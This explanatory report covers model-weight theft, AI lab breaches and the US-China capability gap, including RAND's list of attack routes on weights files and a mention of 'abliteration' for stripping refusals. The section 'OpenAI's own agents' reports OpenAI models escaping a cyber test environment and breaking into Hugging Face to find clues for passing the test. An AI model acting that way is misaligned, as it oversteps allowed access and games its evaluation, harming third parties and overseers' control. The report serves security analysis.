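# Theft of AI model weights and unauthorised access to AI laboratories in the competition between the United States and China

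## What can be taken from an AI laboratory, and how far apart are the two countries?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images or the contents of a screen) and produce text, code or commands to a computer. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. The American companies mostly keep their best models closed. Customers send questions to the company's servers and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model. Many Chinese companies publish their best models for download. Laboratories also have unreleased internal models, which their own staff use.

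Each of these models is stored as a file of numbers. Someone who copied the file from a closed laboratory would have the model without having paid to build it. Such a theft would matter commercially, and the rivalry between the two countries would make it matter politically too. How much it would matter depends on what a laboratory has that an outsider could take, and on how far behind the taker is.

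### Weights, training and inference

A model consists of an architecture, which is the plan for combining numbers, and the weights, which are the numbers themselves. The weights are random before training. In training, a developer feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one; three English words come to about four tokens). The training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of repetitions, the predictions are good. Further rounds reward the model for solving tasks and for answering the way its developer wants, which includes declining harmful requests. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, so a copy of them has the same abilities and, until someone changes it, the same behaviour.

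Training an AI model takes a great deal of processing power, known as compute. The research organisation RAND (2024) collected estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 would have taken a single chip thousands of years. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and capabilities of AI models, estimates that the newer GPT-5 took about three times as many calculations to train as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 more than twenty times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative.

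Inference, the running of a finished model, costs little per answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempt a long simulated attack on a company network, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a run of 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, at roughly $85. Inference gets expensive only in bulk, because a company that answers millions of people at once, or runs thousands of copies of a model as workers, needs whole data centres.

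Finding the right weights for a model is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, which take up one terabyte at one byte per weight or two terabytes at two bytes, and would fit on a few consumer disks. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only two more things to use the model without limits: enough compute for inference, and the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights file.

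The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests foreign models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff lawfully downloaded the Chinese model's published weights, loaded them onto CAISI's own cloud servers and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests, without sending any queries to Z.ai. They used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original's 16, which halves the file size, and found no significant loss of performance. Someone who stole the weights of a closed American model would be in roughly the same position, but without the developer's published instructions for running it.

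### Five things a laboratory can lose

Model weights are the most compact of the things that can be taken from an AI laboratory. These things differ in whether the owner can recover them, whether the taker can adapt them to a new purpose, and how quickly they go out of date.

| Target | Can the owner revoke it? | Can the taker alter it? | Does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, by further training | Yes, from the day of copying |
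| Training know-how | No | Yes, and build on it | Slowly and unevenly |
| Use of a running model | Yes, once the owner notices | No | No, the owner keeps it current |
| A model's answers | Only future ones | Not the model, but the taker can train another on them | Yes, along with the model that wrote them |
| People | Their accounts, not their memory | Yes, people adapt what they know | From the day they leave |

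Weight theft means copying a model's weights file out of its owner's control. The closest observable case is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and what AISI writes about such models also applies to a stolen file. While a model stays on its owner's servers, the owner can monitor its use, block some requests, ban users, patch weaknesses and withdraw the model. Once the weights are out, the owner permanently loses these options, because copies can sit on private machines that nobody monitors. The holder can also retrain the model, and can often easily remove the laboratory's refusal training. CAISI mentions "abliteration" as one common method for removing refusals.

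A stolen set of weights is fixed, so it falls behind as newer models are released. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how quickly this happens. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), it ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Newer American models had overtaken it. A later section covers how much a stolen model is still worth as it ages.

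Training know-how is the methods, code, designs and experience that go into making a strong model. It is harder to guard than the weights, partly because an architecture is a tiny amount of information next to a terabyte of numbers. RAND observes that it can leave a company over a network or in an engineer's head. Far more people also need to know it, since everyone who works on improving the model or speeding it up has to understand how it is built, while hardly anyone needs to read the raw weights. A trick for getting more out of one generation of chips loses its value with that generation, but a better training method can give a company an advantage in every later model until rivals discover it or somebody publishes it. The main limitation for a thief is that know-how doesn't include a trained model, so the thief still has to find the compute and train one.

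Unauthorised access means using a model or entering a laboratory's systems without permission, with or without copying the weights. An intruder without a copy must send every request through the owner's machines, where it leaves traces, and the owner can cut the connection. The intruder cannot retrain the model and can only try to get around its safeguards with prompts. Unlike someone with only a stolen copy, however, the intruder gets the laboratory's improvements to the model, and one who reached an internal model would be using something that customers cannot buy.

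A model's answers are the only item on the list that a laboratory gives out deliberately. A customer who saves enough of them can train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, according to The Korea Times. The laboratory can close the accounts it catches, but it cannot take back answers that someone has already saved.

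People carry the other four in different combinations. Engineers who change employers can lawfully take their experience with them. An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or software agent whose legitimate access someone can misuse, may be able to reach code or even weights. When someone leaves, the company can close their account and sue over trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed and can apply those lessons to designs the company never tried. That knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave, while an insider who stays can keep theirs current.

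### The measured lead

Here, the lead means the number of months by which one country's best models reached a capability before the other's. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers usually estimate it by giving public models the same tests and comparing dates.

Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it fits to results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's gap. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

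Four months is the low end of what Epoch's own data support. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. Its test of significance counted an open model as level with an old leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. That is generous to the open model, and the average gap rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that mark five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, with a score of about 153.5. The average gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

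Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Using its figures to compare the two countries introduces little error for the first half of 2026, because the strongest open models were Chinese (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, far below Kimi K2.6) and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview, at 150.2, was no better than the best open Chinese models.

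AISI's measurement, published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those a technically minded novice can do to those that require an expert with ten years of practice. Each model got five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as a model released five months before it.

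The second kind of test required the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts this result less than the first, because it rests on fewer tests and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

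AISI's method makes the gap look smaller than Epoch's would. AISI measures from one release date to another, so it counts the Chinese model only when it is new. Epoch counts every day, including the weeks when the open model ages while new closed models appear. The date of the test also matters. AISI describes two American models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the jump. By October the top open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

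### GLM-5.2 and the claim of parity

In June and July 2026, many people believed that the gap had nearly closed. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June and ranked its performance between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then among Anthropic's strongest public models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described a weekend of excitement online and praise from prominent people in Silicon Valley for a free model that seemed to match Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out a long task by itself. A month later, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by only 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews'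 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By then, GLM-5.2 had topped a world ranking for agentic coding.

CAISI's assessment of 8 July was less favourable. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a gap of four months.

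CAISI's results on individual tests explain the disagreement better than its headline result does. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, and the two were within a point of each other on a public test of graduate-level science questions. CAISI also wrote a test of its own, PortBench, which it has not published and in which the model has to rebuild a working program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and many of those tests have become so easy that all good models finish near the top. Epoch has also noticed that open models generally tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which is one of its reasons for thinking that its figure of four months may be too low.

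CAISI is part of the US government, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the issue of political interest when CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 has partial support from AISI, which works for a different government, uses different tests and also matched the model with Opus 4.6 in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an individual's calculation from public data, put the lag at 3.4 months, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 well ahead of both models in the comparison. None of these assessments shows parity.

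Percentages like Bloomberg's are hard to convert into a lead in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg's figure had fallen to 3% by the autumn, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A gap of about two points near the top of the scale may represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

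Other reactions to GLM-5.2 had less to do with scores. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said in June that the United States was six to nine months ahead. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, told Axios that China still lacked the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network that summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

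By late November 2026, commentators expected the gap to widen instead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported estimates that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, as rented chips became harder to get and American laboratories made their models harder to distil. On Artificial Analysis's index, which had recently changed its method in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The nine-month figure is a loose forecast. The measurements suggest that the public lead in 2026 was around half a year, though it was shorter when a good Chinese model had just been released and longer on tests that developers could not prepare for.

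### Internal models

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but a thief or spy inside a laboratory would want whatever is newest there. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition.

The size of the correction is easy to write down and hard to fill in. Let $L$ be the public lead, $a$ the time an American laboratory has a capability in-house before the public gets it, and $c$ the same delay in China. The lead between the best models that actually exist is then

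$$L + a - c.$$

The true lead is longer than the public lead if American laboratories hold back finished models for longer than Chinese ones, which they probably do. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A laboratory with the best model in the world also has less need to hurry than a challenger, and Chinese companies that win users by publishing weights have good reason to publish soon. If the Americans delayed release by five months and the Chinese by two, a public lead of six months would be a true lead of nine.

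Those delays are invented because nobody publishes the real ones, and $c$ in particular is a guess. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such a model, but the possibility is a reason to treat the larger lead as likely rather than established.

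### Compute

The two countries are much further apart in chips than in models. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total AI compute and China 12%. Those shares imply a little over a sixfold American advantage, although the commentary elsewhere puts it at tenfold. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records and Chinese production, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

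A third estimate is only half as large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle owned alone. Smuggled chips, which the 5% excludes, probably account for most of the difference. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the compute in the country. That would put China's total at about two million H100 equivalents. Google has about five million, a quarter of the world's stock, so China's share would be about 10%, which agrees with the customs figure. This is rough arithmetic on uncertain numbers, but it suggests that the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

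American export controls bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and from hiring leading foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make such chips. The controls make compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but they do not prevent a company there from gathering enough for one large training run.

China can therefore have a sixth or a seventh of the compute of the United States and still be only half a year behind in models. RAND points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, and a country with a tenth of the world's chips can still concentrate them on a few important projects. It can also train models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5 and came within two points of it on the ECI, five months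 later. Scarcity limits the other uses of compute: how many experiments researchers can try, how many companies can work at the frontier, and how many copies of a finished model can run at once. That last limit would apply to a stolen model as much as to one developed in China.

Domestic production is not about to raise China's share of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Chinese companies have also got round the shortage by using chips in foreign data centres over the internet, which the Chinese shares above do not include. American rules still generally permitted this in April 2026, according to Epoch. Washington has since tightened those rules, and by November, Tom's Hardware reported, chips were standing idle in data centres elsewhere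 in Asia while Z.ai was said to be postponing its next models because it lacked chips.

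## Has anyone stolen or secretly used a leading American model?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This was still true of the leading American models in late November 2026. Between those dates, however, a private group used one of Anthropic's restricted models, criminals gained access to unfinished models at a company that trains and runs models for others, and security testers read internal messages at Anthropic.

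The useful distinctions among these incidents are whether someone copied weights, used a model, or only entered a company's systems, and whether anything beyond an allegation supports the claim. News reports tend to call them all hacks or leaks.

### Two early leaks

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

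Weights were copied in both cases, and neither company could get them back, but nobody had to break in because Meta and Mistral had already given the files to outsiders. The Safety Report's finding only makes sense if leaks of this kind don't count as theft, which seems a fair use of the word. Neither model was among the best of its time. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, and Meta gave away the next version of LLaMA that summer. The two cases are good evidence that a file sent to many recipients will get out, but they don't help much in judging the risk to a file that never leaves the laboratory.

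### Outsiders on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. In testing it had found thousands of unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

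A handful of people who were not on the list started using the model the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group part of the access it needed. The group found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models.

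Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group knew about Anthropic's habits partly from information hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that helps AI laboratories train their models. Fortune (2026) had reported on 2 April that Lapsus$, a group known for stealing login details by deception, had published samples of what it said was Mercor's data: Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. The samples did not include a model. If Bloomberg's account is right, though, information from the breach helped outsiders find Anthropic's most closely held product within hours of its announcement.

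Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that vendor. The contractor's role, the guessed address, the Mercor connection and the length of the access all depend on Bloomberg's report, as does the claim that the group was merely curious and did not use the model for attacks.

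The best evidence for the story is the screenshots and live demonstration that the group gave Bloomberg. Screenshots are easy to fake, but a live demonstration is much harder, so the group very likely could use the model. The only evidence of what they did with it when no journalist was watching is their own account.

The group used Mythos, but there is no sign that anyone copied its weights, so Anthropic or the vendor could still cut off the group's access. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously for two weeks, which is a long time for anyone searching a particular program for flaws, and still had access when the story came out.

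David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He added that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. He is right that such wide access makes a leak likely, but his claim about China is a guess for which he offered no evidence. A capable intelligence service would surely have wanted the same access, but the Discord group had a member inside a contractor, and nothing in the public account points to a Chinese user.

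### Unfinished models at Fireworks AI

The incident closest to a new weight theft happened at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that trains and runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The company at first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. But TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that, according to a later update, the intruders had reached datasets, incomplete models and "secrets" (passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems) for a limited set of accounts. The company's bulletin, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, refers to "incomplete model weights".

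It is not clear how bad that is. Fireworks reported that intruders had access to the files, which does not necessarily mean they copied them. "Incomplete" could describe a model saved halfway through training, which would run and which a thief could train further, or a file with parts missing, which may be useless. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and because the company specialises in open-weight models, many were probably adaptations of models that anyone can download. The closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic had no obvious reason to be there. The Safety Report's finding therefore still holds for leading models, although it would need a caveat if someone showed that the intruders had copied a customer's weights.

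Intruders broke into Fireworks again on 23 and 24 October. They attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, got from there onto the machines and ran their own program. They reached tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Bloomberg's reporting relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026).

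Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed the earlier break-in on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. UNN says that nobody had identified the later attackers. Fireworks describes the attacks as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. If that was the motive at Fireworks, the attackers were looking for access to resell and came across weights along the way.

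The keys stolen from Fireworks included one that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, had given it for access to some of Cursor's stored data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that the attacker used this key to copy records of AI agents' coding sessions, found more credentials in them, and by the end of October had placed a doctored copy of an Anthropic programming extension in Cursor's online marketplace. The copy, which tried to install a backdoor on each user's computer, stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Engineers at AI laboratories use tools of this kind all day, but there is no report that this one got anyone into a laboratory.

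In 2024, researchers at the security firm Wiz presented a year of work in which they broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run models for others. They reached customers' private models, datasets and code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The services fixed the flaws, and the researchers advised them to isolate customers from one another more strictly.

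### Anthropic's Slack

Also in October 2026, security testers from a startup called Cathedral got into internal systems at Anthropic. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's systems. The startup was only a few months old, and its founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

The Washington Post published the story on 26 October, based on Cathedral's own report. Inc. Russia gives one of the fuller retellings. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, including staff discussions of the company's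 most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the testers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, they had not reached source code or model weights. The company said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

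Both companies had a financial interest in how the findings were received. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the American military and government, so it benefits from alarm, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, now head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings, called them serious and said they revealed a gap in how Anthropic handles its software suppliers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident the "scariest hack" of a busy period, noting that both Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their work on Slack.

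That last point makes the case serious even though nobody accessed the weights, because staff messages about an unreleased model can contain training know-how. It is unclear how much of this material Cathedral's agents could read. The case belongs in the category of systems entered, and the people who entered had been invited to try.

In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the technical details of the company's models. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of a July 2024 New York Times report, says that the forum was separate from OpenAI's other systems and that the hacker did not obtain login details for them. The breach therefore exposed only employees' discussions, which may have been more useful to a rival developer than to a thief looking for a model file.

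Most of these cases involved a supplier. The Discord group went through a contractor, Cathedral through business software, and the later Fireworks intruders through a cloud provider. In November 2025 an attacker took names, email addresses and other data about OpenAI's developer customers from Mixpanel, a company that measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The data were not very sensitive, but they would help someone write a convincing fraudulent message to those customers. Laboratories do not control their suppliers' security, so they can be exposed even if they guard their own machines well.

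### OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out a cyberattack. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, got out of the closed environment where the test was supposed to stay and reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the site might hold clues to passing the test.

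According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the damage known on 16 July was unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. It already knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but did not say whose system it was. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility the following Tuesday.

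This incident is again graded "systems entered", because no person stole anything and no foreign state was involved. It is relevant to theft because AI agents working in a laboratory have insider access, and these agents exceeded what their owner had allowed and obtained credentials. They were apparently trying to pass a test, but an outsider who steered such agents would already have access behind the laboratory's outer defences.

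### Links to China

Only one incident on record has an established link to the Chinese state, and the evidence for that link is the affected company's own statement. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty targets worldwide. According to Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 144*, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* calls the attacks "semi-autonomous". The hackers took data from their targets, not weights from Anthropic, and used a model that the company sells.

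Artificial Ignorance suggests this may be a sign that American models were more effective or reliable for such work than Chinese ones. That is plausible, though a hacker may use whatever is at hand, and a commercial product costs little to try. The case does show that Chinese state hackers have found an American model useful. They did not need to steal it while they could use it through an account, but they would have more reason to steal a model like Mythos, which Anthropic would not sell them.

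Other reported links are weaker. Google's report on LLMjacking describes a Chinese actor, tracked as UNC6993, that cost its victims more than $100,000. TechRadar does not connect this actor to Fireworks or the Chinese government. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involves China but concerns trade secrets, not weights. American accusations of distillation against Chinese developers concern models' outputs. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* mentions the arrest in October 2026 of a Saudi citizen on suspicion of bugging an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco.

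| Case | Grade | Who did it | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights copied (leak) | Unknown | None established |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Systems entered | Unnamed hacker | None established |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Weights copied (leak) | A customer's employee | None established |
| Claude Code attacks, 2025 | Model used | State-sponsored group | Yes, according to Anthropic |
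| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Model used | Private online group | None established |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Systems entered | OpenAI's own models | None |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Systems entered, incomplete weights reached | Criminals; later attackers unidentified | None established |
| Anthropic's Slack, October 2026 | Systems entered | American security testers | None |
| OpenAI conference room, October 2026 | Alleged | Saudi suspect | None |

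The Cathedral case shows how easily an incident can seem linked to China when it is not. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told The Washington Post that if a group of young people with a new company could get in, the Chinese might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable, but it is not evidence that China has done anything.

### How much does silence prove?

If no theft is on the public record, how confident can anyone be that none has happened? Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a probability $p$ that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and that the public would have heard of such a theft by now with probability $d$. If the public has heard nothing, the probability should fall to

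$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 20% and $d$ is 90%, the absence of public reports lowers the probability of a theft to about 2%. If $d$ is 25%, the probability only falls to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the result depends heavily on $d$. The public hears of a theft only if somebody notices it and then somebody talks. If each of those has an even chance, $d$ is 25%.

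State hackers can go unnoticed for years. In 2013 the security company Mandiant reported that a unit of the Chinese army had stayed inside its victims' networks for about a year on average, and in one case for almost five. In 2024 American agencies said that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. These are only the operations that investigators eventually found. The frontier models of 2026 are mostly less than a year old, so a theft of one could easily still be undiscovered.

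A company that knows about a break-in may still misjudge what it lost. Fireworks investigated, reported no evidence of access to customers' models, and then had to correct its report. A company's statement that it has found no evidence of theft is therefore less reliable early on than after a long investigation, and less reliable still if the company did not keep detailed records of who opened which file.

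Companies do not always disclose a breach. When the hacker got into OpenAI's forum in 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, the FBI or any other authority, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. Uber, by contrast, had to notify the authorities in several American states after the Fireworks breach, because the intruders had taken drivers' licences. In these two cases, disclosure depended on whether personal data was involved. Model weights or discussions of training methods may contain no personal data and yet matter far more to a foreign government.

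Embarrassment also discourages companies from disclosing breaches. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, says that companies often fear damage to their brand and try to keep incidents "under the radar", according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. An AI laboratory would have more at stake than most companies, because it would have to tell investors that a rival might have its main asset, and tell a government already worried about China that it had failed to protect that asset. After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, criticised the company's security as too weak against foreign states. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking internal information and says that his criticism had nothing to do with the dismissal.

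The lack of any reported theft is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Criminals usually need to reveal what they have stolen to get a ransom, a buyer or a reputation. Lapsus$, for example, put samples of Mercor's data on its own website. If a gang like this had stolen the weights of a leading model, there would probably be some sign of it by now. An intelligence service gains nothing by announcing a theft, and it can run a copy on its own machines without giving the owner any further sign of it.

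There are reasons not to set $d$ too low, even for a state. Laboratories employ many people who talk to journalists, and the forum breach did eventually come out. The American government has publicly accused Chinese developers of distillation, and it would have a stronger political reason to publicise a proven theft of weights, unless doing so would reveal how it knew. An undetected or undisclosed theft by a state is quite possible, but the public record gives no particular reason to believe that one has happened.

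## How hard would it be for a state to steal the weights?

Intelligence services do not disclose which systems they can break into, so the best public evidence comes from people who have worked in government security or at AI companies. RAND interviewed 32 of them for its 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier laboratories, and two insider-threat specialists.

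### RAND's attackers and their routes

RAND used the interviews and the published literature to list 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to a weights file. It included most of them because it found evidence that somebody had used them in a real attack on a digital system. It added a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used without any public record.

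| Category of attack | Vectors | Did the experts agree on how feasible it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Largely |
| Misusing existing logins and keys | 4 | Largely |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Largely |
| Going round the main security system | 3 | Largely |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Only that it is very uncertain |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | No |
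| Physical access | 7 | No |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | No |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion | 5 | No |

Two of the five AI-specific vectors exploit a model's answers and don't require a copy of the weights file. The rest of the list is mostly ordinary espionage and hacking. Defending well against one category gives a company little protection against the others; a well-configured login system, for example, won't stop an employee who has taken a bribe.

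RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals looking for easy targets, and OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders. OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies. OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, which can involve about 1,000 experts and a budget of $1 billion. Because the classes describe operations rather than countries, China could run an OC4 operation against one laboratory and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wanted each model. RAND used the same five classes in a 2026 report on protecting training know-how.

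The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out that one attack against an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A high score doesn't mean that an attacker of that class could steal a frontier model, because stealing the weights usually takes several successful attacks in a row and a frontier laboratory should be harder to enter than the average company.

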